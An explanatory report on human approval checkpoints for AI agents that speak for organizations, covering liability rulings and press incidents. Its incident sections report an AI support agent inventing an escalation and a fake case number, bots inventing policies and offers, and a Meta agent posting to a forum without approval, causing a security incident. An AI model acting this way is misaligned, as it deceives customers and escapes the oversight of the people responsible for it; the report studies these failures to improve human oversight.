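# Approval checkpoints for AI agents that publish or speak under an organization's name

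## What an approval checkpoint is and when an agent speaks for an organization

An approval checkpoint, or "gate" for short, is a point at which software holds an AI agent's action until a named person approves, changes or rejects it. An agent is an AI system that can produce text and also act through tools, for example by sending an email or publishing a post. Companies and public bodies now use agents to answer customers, write to suppliers, post online and quote prices, and recipients take those words as the organization's own. Courts have begun to do the same. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. A checkpoint is one way to make sure somebody responsible sees such a statement before it goes out.

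Checkpoints also guard other actions, such as deleting files or running code, and much of the research on them comes from programming. This report covers outbound statements, meaning any message, post, document or offer that reaches someone else as coming from the organization. A programmer can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but an organization can't undo a customer's having read an email.

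### How an agent comes to speak for an organization

A language model on its own only produces text. If an employee asks one for help with a complaint and it writes "we will refund you in full", nobody has promised anything, because only the employee has seen the sentence. It can become a promise once the model has a tool to send it and an account to send it from.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), breaks an agent into parts. The model plans and writes. Instructions in ordinary language set its role and limits, and a memory may carry facts from earlier conversations. Tools connect it to other systems, such as a mail server, a customer database or a payment service. Controls, including access limits and human approvals, restrict what the agent can do, and logs record what it did.

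IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. For outbound statements, the action-space matters first. An agent that follows a rigid script can embarrass the whole organization if it can post from the press office's account, while a highly autonomous research agent can't if it has no way to communicate externally. An agent's ability to publish can be easy to overlook, because some agents operate a computer and browser directly. IMDA points out that these agents can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing. Such an agent can send email without an email tool if the browser is already logged in to webmail.

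When an agent sends a message under a company's name, the recipient sees a support address, a verified social media account or a chat window with the company's logo, and usually cannot tell whether a person read the message first. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tying that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether the agent acted independently or on someone's behalf. These records help the organization work out afterwards who is responsible for a message, but the customer does not see them.

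For contracts, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted in 2024, supports the customer's position. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not defeat the attribution. The model law is an international template and has legal force only where a legislature has enacted it.

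An agent that talks to outsiders also takes input from them. One IMDA case study describes Stability Solutions, a blockchain company with 26 agents across its internal functions. When the company built its first outward-facing agent, to answer questions about its products, it judged the risk higher because untrusted outsiders could try to compromise the agent. It therefore gave the agent a specially selected set of data.

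### The path of one message

Suppose a customer writes to an online furniture shop. The sofa arrived with a torn cover and the customer wants the money back. The shop's agent handles support mail, and the reply takes this path:

1. Before any of this, a manager has written the agent's instructions and chosen its tools.
2. The customer's request comes in, and the agent looks up the order and the returns policy.
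3. The agent drafts a reply offering a full refund.
4. The agent calls its email tool, which means that the model outputs a structured request naming the tool, the recipient and the text. The checkpoint sits here: software holds the request and shows it to the approver, the person who decides.
5. The approver agrees, edits the draft or rejects it. On approval, the software runs the request and the email leaves.
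6. If the reply was wrong, somebody finds out, often from the customer, and the shop has to correct it or honor it.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, shows how the hold at step 4 works in software. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the pending request with a saved state. The shop's application collects the decision and resumes the run where it stopped. The application can store the state and load it later, so the approver can take minutes or days. Other suppliers offer similar holds. In Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation, sending an email is the first example of a call that needs a person's approval, and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists external communications, along with payments and deletions, among the operations that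 need oversight.

The checkpoint is one of several points where a person can step in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, lists seven: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream of actions, intervening partway, inspecting the result and investigating an incident. The information and workload differ at each point. The manager who writes the furniture shop's instructions has no particular customer's case to look at. The approver sees one draft and perhaps the order it concerns. Whoever reads complaints learns exactly what went wrong, but too late to prevent it. When the agent asks for approval matters more than whether there is an approval button. An agent that asks only after doing something irreversible is providing what the survey calls "notification rather than control".

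### Four kinds of outbound statement

How much a checkpoint can do, and how much it costs in delay, depends on what the agent is sending.

| Kind | How many people it reaches | How fast it goes out | Whether the organization can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat reply | One customer per chat, though the agent may hold many chats at once | Within seconds, while the customer waits | No, it can only add a correction |
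| One-to-one message, such as an email | One person or a short list | Seconds after release, but the recipient can usually wait for it | Rarely, and only under narrow conditions |
| Public post or document | Potentially anyone | At once on publication, at a time the organization usually chooses | It can delete the original but not other people's copies |
| Commitment (a price, a refund, a contract term) | Often one customer, or everyone if the offer is public | As fast as the channel that carries it | Deleting the words may leave the obligation standing |

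Live chat is hard to put behind an approval checkpoint, partly because the customer is waiting and partly because a chat reply is the agent's own output, whereas an email goes out through a tool. The approvals in OpenAI's guide apply to tool calls; for the final text, the guide offers an automatic check. A shop could therefore require approval for every tool its agent has, and chat replies would still reach customers without approval.

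Email is hard to take back once it is sent. Microsoft allows recall in Outlook within an organization if the sender and recipient both have work or school accounts and the recipient has not yet opened the message. Recall between organizations is now possible too, but as the trade site Office 365 for IT Pros explained in *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026), it works only if the receiving organization has switched the feature on and put the sender on a list of permitted outsiders. Neither kind of recall works for a shop writing to a customer's personal address. Gmail has an "undo send" button that works for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that the message cannot be recalled, as the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns its staff and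 students. Such a short window does little for an organization whose agent sends mail while nobody is watching the outbox. IMDA lists "sending communications" as an irreversible action, along with making payments and permanently deleting data.

Commitments differ from the other kinds of statement in their content and can appear in any channel. The sofa reply is both an email and a commitment, and an agent can also quote a price in a chat or put a delivery guarantee in a published brochure. IMDA notes that actions that trigger further obligations, such as entering into a contract or a sale, are hard to reverse. An organization that sorts statements by channel alone will handle a refund offer the same way as a parcel-tracking update sent through the same channel.

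### Approving, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

Writers on oversight commonly place the human "in", "on" or "over" the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records a usage in which a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The prepositions are easy to mix up. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a clearer test based on whether the process can produce its output without the person. The person is a gate if it cannot, and a switch if it runs by default and the person can only stop or change it.

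If an organization requires a person's approval before release, nothing goes out while that person is at lunch, but if the person can only interrupt, everything still goes out. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation levels. At level five the computer acts only if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Although the levels are adjacent, a human who doesn't respond blocks the action at level five and allows it at level six. Gmail's undo window is an example of level six.

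After-the-fact review means checking a sample of statements once they have gone out. It can improve later messages but not the ones already sent. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied an AI learning assistant that discussed statistics exercises with 159 students at a German university. Over three months, eight tutors read anonymized logs of the chats and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, after students had already received the assistant's explanations. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw, so the team used it to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

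Baum and Laux distinguish review before release from after-the-fact review by whether the person can act before the output takes effect. An editor who reads the day's queued posts every evening, before any go live, is still reviewing before release despite the delay.

Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", while Faas and colleagues, who include Baum, write that a gate people pass as a matter of routine supplies no oversight at all. These statements are compatible because a gate can exist without providing oversight. Software can hold every email until somebody presses "approve", but it cannot make that person read the email.

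### Why the reading is the weak point

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. IMDA considers it a particular danger with systems that have been reliable in the past. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, most of them harmless. Automation bias can affect how a reviewer judges the first draft of the morning, before fatigue has built up over the day.

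The catch rate is the share of bad items that a reviewer, human or automated, stops. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 drafts and 20 of them contain a serious error. An approver who stops 15 of the 20 has a catch rate of 75%. An approver who clicks "approve" on all 1,000 is right 98% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. A low number of rejections therefore doesn't show whether the agent is good or the approver has stopped looking.

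The central difficulty with all checkpoints is that they protect only if the person reads what they approve, and people read less as the number of items grows, partly because they have less time for each one. If the furniture shop's agent drafts 2,000 emails a day and one employee must approve them all in eight hours, each email gets about 14 seconds, without breaks. At a minute each, the job would take more than four full-time people, and the shop would lose much of what it hoped to gain from the agent. For this reason, IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale.

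Hiring more approvers would provide enough people to review every message, but they might not review each one carefully. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the quality of review can fall when requests come too often or under time pressure. In the trials behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, testers caught about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Better agents may make the job harder, since an approver who has seen 300 sound drafts in a row has little reason to expect anything wrong with the next one. Attention is limited, so every harmless message an organization adds to the queue leaves less of it for riskier messages, such as a refund offer.

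## Working out when the organization must stand behind what its agent said

The attention a message deserves from an approver depends partly on what the organization will owe if the message is wrong, which depends on who complains and about what. A customer who acted on a false statement can claim compensation but must show a loss. A customer who accepted an offer can hold the organization to it, even before losing anything. A consumer association, or a business maligned by a statement, can sometimes get a court to forbid the statement even if nobody has lost money.

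Few courts have ruled on whether an organization must stand behind what its AI agent said, and most of the rulings come from lower courts or were open to appeal when commentators wrote about them. The word "agent" can also mislead, because in law it means a person or company with the power to act for somebody else, the principal. An AI agent is not a legal person, so judges have had to find other reasons for treating its words as the organization's own.

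### Air Canada's answer about bereavement fares

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after the trip.

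Moffatt bought the outbound ticket that day and the return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduced rate. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

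| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a service provider dealing with a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The reply contradicted the airline's own page, and its representative had admitted that the words were misleading |
| Air Canada made it negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
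| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied |

The link to the correct page did not help Air Canada, because the airline never explained why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot or have to check one part of its website against another.

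The airline also argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected this because a chatbot is part of the website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, the technology writers Schneier and Sanders (2026) attribute the phrase to Air Canada, but it is the tribunal's summary of the airline's position.

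Moffatt asked for C$880. The two tickets had cost C$1,630.36. An airline employee had estimated the bereavement fare at about C$380 each way, and Rivers accepted that figure because Air Canada, which was best placed to know, offered no other. With taxes and charges, the flights should have cost C$979.48, so the damages were the difference, C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

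The decision is a weaker guide to the law than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave this tribunal little evidence. It provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. It relied on its tariff, the airline's standard conditions, without supplying the relevant part, so Rivers did not have to decide whether such conditions could protect a company. He also did not have to say what reasonable care in running a chatbot involves. A company that could show careful testing and a working approval checkpoint would have a better defence against a negligence claim than Air Canada had.

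The ruling also concerns a misleading statement rather than a contract. The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the wrong information, while a contract claim would have aimed to give Moffatt what was promised in the chatbot's reply. The two amounts would have been much the same here, but they can differ. Suppose the furniture shop's agent offers a refund that the customer isn't entitled to, and the shop corrects the error before the customer acts on it. A misrepresentation claim fails because the customer has lost nothing, so the shop would have to pay only if the offer was a binding promise.

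### A clinic's chatbot and Google's search summaries

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a company responsible for its chatbot's answers without asking whether anyone had lost money. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, had sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Aesthetify's managing directors, two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, have never completed specialist training. When someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes and offered an appointment. When asked for their exact titles, it replied "specialists in aesthetic medicine", a title that does not exist in Germany.

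Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The court considered the decision to put the chatbot on the website sufficient. It compared the chatbot to an online generator of contract documents, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated in 2021 as a means by which its operator acted. After the association's warning letter, the company switched the chatbot off, added an instruction to its prompt and installed a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped. The court took this as proof that the company had control over the chatbot.

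The company said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, and that these contained no false claims about the directors. The court held that the company was liable for its own conduct, not for failing to supervise a third party, so it could not avoid liability by calling the error unforeseeable. The judges added that even if foreseeability mattered, the company should have foreseen the problem, because people considering cosmetic procedures will obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications. They did not decide whether a company is also liable for errors that a user provokes with a leading question.

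The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, under threat of fines of up to €250,000, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. It was enough that the false titles could influence a customer's decision, so the association did not have to find a patient who had been misled. The court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

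Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), decided a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates for some searches. In January 2026, a search for a publishing house and the German word for "scam" had produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word for "scam". None of the linked pages connected the publishing house or its subsidiary with the dubious firms whose practices the summary described.

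German courts usually don't require search engines to check what they link to until someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused Google that protection. They treated the summary as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the distinction as "authorship rather than retrieval". The judges also considered that, if Google were not liable, the publishers could not sue the linked websites instead, because those websites had never made the claims.

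This was an interim injunction, and some of the publishers' requests failed. The publishers had complained to Google before going to court, so the judges did not have to decide whether a duty to check begins only with a complaint. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* says the ruling can be appealed, and the website Xpert.Digital quotes a response, evidently from Google, announcing a plan to appeal.

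Other German decisions on AI-generated text have had mixed results. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but, as PPC Land reports, dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. That month, according to Vetrugno, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a Berlin court refused an injunction to a perfume company that objected to AI-generated content about imitation scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the Berlin and Munich rulings as parts of an emerging debate. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because the perfume company sued under trade mark and competition law, while the publishers were defending their reputation.

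### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court, in China, reached the opposite result for the company. In June 2025, a user of a general-purpose chat app asked about admissions at a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, it repeated the claim and generated an offer to pay 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if the information was wrong. The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026) reports that after the user supplied the university's official admissions information, the app conceded the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued for 9,999 yuan.

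On the promise, the court held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot declare an intention to be bound. It also could not act as the company's messenger, agent or representative. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court added that the developer had not authorized the system to express intentions on its behalf.

In ruling on the false information, the court classified generated content as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault and harm, and he proved neither. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the invented campus had not affected his later decisions, and that the developer had warned users that answers might be inaccurate and had applied the industry's usual measures to improve them. CTILS dates the judgment to December 2025, while Ivy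 Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

### Where the rulings conflict

The difference comes mostly from the facts. Air Canada and Aesthetify had put chatbots on their websites to talk to customers about their own services. The Hangzhou app was a general assistant answering a question about a university its company didn't run. A user has little reason to think that a software company has decided to pay 100,000 yuan because its app generated the offer during an argument. A claim like Moffatt's would also have failed without a loss.

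Google had to answer for a statement in an AI Overview even though AI Overviews cover almost any subject, so the distinction between a service channel and a general assistant does not always determine whether an organization is responsible. The publishers wanted Google to stop repeating a damaging falsehood about them, and German law did not require them to prove fault for that. They were not trying to enforce a promise, so the Munich judgment does not establish whether searchers could have collected if the summary had offered them €10,000 for finding an error.

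The courts disagree about how much control companies have over what their AI systems say. The Hangzhou court thought developers have limited ability to control a model's answers and that strict liability could hold back innovation. The German courts held that a company that sets up a system and decides how it works has enough control to be responsible for its output. The German position is easier to defend for a chatbot with a narrow job. Aesthetify could have listed the questions patients were likely to ask, but the developer of a general assistant could not do the same for its users.

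The Hangzhou court's view that an AI system cannot declare an intention should give a shop little comfort. Alone, that view would free any company from its sales agent's offers, but the court also relied on the lack of authorization. A shop that gives its agent the job of granting refunds has authorized it to do so. China's E-Commerce Law of 2018 also gives legal effect to contracts that a party concludes through an automated system.

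Schneier and Sanders want the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, they argue, a company could replace its staff with software and both save on wages and escape responsibility for mistakes. They accept that some uses of AI would then stop being profitable. Their argument is strongest where a company has chosen to put an agent between itself and its customers. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may already be holding companies "effectively" strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. That description fits Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where negligence was one of the elements and Air Canada barely contested it.

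### An offer for a used BMW

A dispute in Toronto, which CBC News reported in 2026, raised the question of contract more directly, although it never reached a court. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, and The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* both retell it from CBC's report:

1. Zach Giacomelli faced a large repair bill for his 2021 BMW X3 and asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy the car back. "Quinn" answered by text, asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it.
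2. Giacomelli asked for C$28,000. Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and proposed that he come in to "lock it in today at 3:30".
3. Moments later, a salesperson called. Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was a mistake, and the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most.
4. CBC contacted the dealership, which then reinstated the offer of C$27,162.79.

The sales manager explained that, after an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot mistook the amount owed on the car for the amount the dealership was willing to pay. Another employee noticed the mistake, according to *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer.

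In common-law systems such as Ontario's, a contract needs an offer and an acceptance of that same offer. Answering with different terms is a counteroffer, which rejects the original. The person who made an offer can usually withdraw it if the withdrawal reaches the other side before they accept. On this basis, *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, an article by the dealers' association UCDA, concludes that no contract arose, because Giacomelli had rejected the C$27,162.79 offer by asking for more and the salesperson had withdrawn it before he could change his mind. The association adds that Ontario law requires a signed written contract, and that a human salesperson would need to be registered with OMVIC, the province's car dealer regulator.

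The association does not mention Quinn's reply to the counteroffer, which weakens its first argument. Giacomelli's C$28,000 was itself an offer, and Quinn may have accepted it with "sounds reasonable" and an appointment the same day. If so, the parties had agreed on C$28,000 and the salesperson called too late. But "lock it in" may also mean the deal still had to be concluded at the dealership. A lawyer CBC consulted thought it reasonable to believe an agreement was in place. The association's better argument is that there was no signed document, which holds on either reading of the chat.

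The dealership ended up honoring an offer about C$7,000 above its own valuation, though it had a reasonable argument that it owed nothing. An organization that considers only whether a court would enforce its agent's offer will underestimate how much a mistaken offer can cost.

### Authority, mistake and contracts made by software

If a human salesperson had texted the offer, the dealership would have gained little by pointing out that it had privately told staff not to price cars. The law distinguishes actual authority, which is what the principal has permitted, from apparent authority, which is what the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe it has permitted. That belief has to come from something the company did, such as giving the employee a title, a company account and the job of dealing with customers, and not just from the employee's claim to have authority.

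A program cannot be an agent in this sense, because the law of agency deals with persons, but the same reasoning is a useful guide to what customers may assume. BMW Toronto let Quinn use a human name, text customers for the dealership and discuss buying their cars. The developer in Hangzhou had done nothing comparable to suggest that its app could give away money. A line in an agent's prompt that forbids offers above C$20,000 is a private instruction, and a customer who never sees it can't take it into account.

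Approval at a checkpoint can also give an agent actual authority. If a manager who is authorized to set prices approves an offer, the company can no longer argue that the agent exceeded its powers in making it. The approver therefore needs authority over what they approve, and needs to understand that approval commits the company.

In common-law systems, a company that makes an offer by mistake can generally escape the contract only if it shows that the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. Suppose the furniture shop's agent quotes €12 for a sofa that normally costs €1,200. A customer who immediately orders ten has probably seen the error, and a court is unlikely to enforce the order. If the agent quoted €1,020, the same customer would assume the sofa was on sale. An approver is most likely to catch absurd offers, which the company also has the best chance of escaping, and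 more likely to miss a wrong but plausible price, which would be harder to escape.

Many legislatures settled long ago that a contract can be valid even if a machine took part in making it. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Under the Act, such a program can form a contract with a person, or with another program even if nobody knew what the two programs were doing. Ordinary contract law still determines whether there was an offer and an acceptance, and on what terms.

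The Act also lets a customer who mistakenly orders 100 chairs instead of 10 cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the customer reports it promptly and has not benefited from the order. A business whose own program makes an error generally has to rely on the law of mistake. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 likewise allows a contract between an electronic agent and an individual. The dealers' association was therefore too quick to suggest that existing law does not provide for chatbots that conclude contracts, though special rules for car sales may still prevent a chatbot from concluding one.

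These statutes date from a time when the typical program displayed a fixed price and recorded an order, whereas a language model can invent an offer that nobody programmed. UNCITRAL's 2024 model law attributes an automated system's action to the person using the system. But the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For a shop's agent, a price of €12 would probably meet both conditions, while one of €1,020 would meet neither.

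### Blaming the AI, labels and disclaimers

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars the defense that Air Canada tried. It covers civil claims for harm from an AI system that the defendant "developed, modified, or used". DLA Piper explains that such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still contest causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the claimant was partly to blame. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no US ruling similar to *Moffatt* or Hamm.

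The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), takes the same position. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), states that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

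The CMA also asks for a "human in the loop", but its examples describe review after the agent has spoken, which is looser than an approval checkpoint. For an agent that handles refunds, it wants someone with suitable experience to review exchanges regularly and correct the prompts when a pattern of errors appears. Some other rules require review before publication.

A label telling customers that they are dealing with AI serves a different purpose from a disclaimer about accuracy. It keeps the company from misleading customers about whom they are talking to, but it does not correct false answers or tell customers that the agent's offers aren't binding. The CMA expects a label wherever the fact that people are dealing with AI might affect their decisions. Giacomelli, who had taken Quinn for a person, told CBC that he felt embarrassed and angry. In the EU, the AI Act requires disclosure from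 August 2026, as the lawyer Marian Klingebiel notes in a contribution to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026).

Courts have differed on how much general warnings that AI makes mistakes should count. In Hangzhou, they helped show that the developer had taken care. In Hamm, Aesthetify argued that customers know chatbots are unreliable and would look at the doctors' profiles. The judges knew of no basis for that, and thought that many people trust an answer more because it comes from a machine and that a company expecting its customers to distrust a chatbot would be unlikely to install one. Google made a similar argument in Munich and lost, partly because the summary itself contained no sign that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning might have helped Google there, but a warning to searchers does little for a publisher whose reputation the summary damages.

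A specific notice can protect the organization better in a contract dispute. For example, a notice in the chat window could state that the agent cannot agree prices and that an offer becomes binding only when a named salesperson confirms it by email. A customer who has read this will find it hard to claim that the agent seemed to have authority. The notice has to appear where the customer will see it before relying on an offer, and the agent's messages must not contradict it. Even if BMW Toronto had displayed such a notice, Quinn's invitation to "lock it in today" could still have led a customer to think that the deal needed no further approval.

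## Tracing how unapproved statements got out

Most wrong statements by AI agents never lead to a lawsuit. Typically, a customer posts a screenshot, a reporter calls and the company apologizes. Press reports on such cases contain little about liability, but they are often more useful than a court judgment for learning how the statement got out and who could have stopped it. The incidents below are from 2025 and 2026. In some, the company had no checkpoint on replies to customers. In one, an agent posted an answer meant only for the person who asked for it. In others, people passed on text they had not checked, or the public could not tell whose words they were reading.

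### Support replies that nobody read first

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool from the startup Anysphere, began getting logged out when they switched devices. Those who wrote to support received an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist. The story spread on Hacker News and Reddit, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized on Reddit. A bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections apparently caused the logouts, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The company fixed the bug, refunded the developer who had raised the problem and began labeling AI replies to support emails.

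Anysphere could have held this reply for approval, since it was an email and not a live chat. An approver who knew that the company had no such policy could have rejected the reply without knowing about the bug. The AI label addresses the complaint that Sam, like BMW Toronto's Quinn, had passed for a person, but it won't keep the bot from inventing another policy. Truell described AI-assisted responses as the "first filter" for support email, which suggests that the bot kept answering customers before any employee had read their messages.

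A reviewer would have needed more than a quick look in the case of Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription. The trade writer Charlie Mitchell recounts the case in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (2026), drawing on the original report in SmartCompany. A co-founder had emailed subscribers that prices would rise by "a few dollars". Because of a typo, one customer's email said the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24 rolls, when the new price was also for 48. The customer wrote back to question the increase.

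The company's agent replied that the subscription "will indeed be changing", repeated the wrong figures and apologized for "unclear messaging". CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* calculates that the price per roll would have risen from $1.38 to $2.90. The correct figure was about $1.45. After the error came to light, the company shut the agent down, sent the customer a correction and announced it had fixed the root cause. Neither Mitchell nor CXM reports the cause.

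The agent's draft matched the email the customer had received, so an approver who compared the two would have missed the mistake. To catch it, the approver would have had to check the current price list or the announcement that had gone to everyone else. CXM recommends that an agent look up a disputed price again in the system that holds it, and pass the conversation to a person if it can't.

Agents had previously confirmed false information that customers put to them. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) described a man who found a suspicious phone number online and asked the Meta AI chatbot in Facebook Messenger whether it was a Facebook help line. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer.

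An answer can also be wrong because the rules have changed. In August 2026, the financial app Revolut had waived its usual early termination fee for some customers after it changed their plan. Its automated support reportedly told one of them that leaving would cost £55, when it should have been free, according to Subscription Insider's *Revolut AI Misfires as Subscribers Try to Downgrade After Plan Change* (2026). An approver who knew the standard terms but not the waiver would probably have approved that answer.

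In April 2026, Facebook's support agent made a different kind of false statement, about its own actions. Daniel Fisk Bennett, a video maker in Washington state, needed his legal name on his Facebook page to get paid. He spent days messaging the agent and asked for a human. KIRO 7, a local television station, reports that the agent claimed to be "actually escalating" the matter, promised that a human would respond soon and gave him a case number. When Bennett asked whether it had made up the ticket to satisfy him, the agent's reply began "Yeah, kinda" and described the number as fake.

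That admission is weak evidence by itself. A model's explanation of why it wrote something is more generated text, and Bennett had asked a leading question. But the admission is plausible because he had spent days asking for a human without getting one. Facebook changed the name about a month after he first ran into the problem, while KIRO 7 was interviewing him. Bennett complained to the state's attorney general. Meta, which owns Facebook, did not answer the station's three requests for comment.

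Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that inventing a ticket number is a valid solution for a system built to satisfy users, provided the user believes it. An approver might have believed it too, because a sentence with a case number looks like routine support mail, and the only way to find the fault is to look up the number in the ticket system. Software can do that more easily than a person, or can refuse to send any case number that the ticket system has not issued. The promise of a human response was also a commitment, and Facebook could have kept it only if an employee knew about it.

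### An answer that skipped the draft stage

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there. The Information, which broke the story based on internal messages and an incident report, writes that the engineer had not approved the post. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was meant to see the reply.

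Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, Meta employees could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The company said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

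Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer identified the answer as automated, and that the employee who acted on it could have avoided the incident by making other checks. All of this may be true, but it leaves the checking to whoever reads the post. The engineer who had asked for the analysis was better placed to question it before anyone else relied on it.

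It is less certain that an approval step would have prevented the incident. The Verge could not establish whether the engineer had intended to post the answer. If so, the engineer might have tested the advice first, as The Verge suggests a person could have done, or might have found it convincing and posted it.

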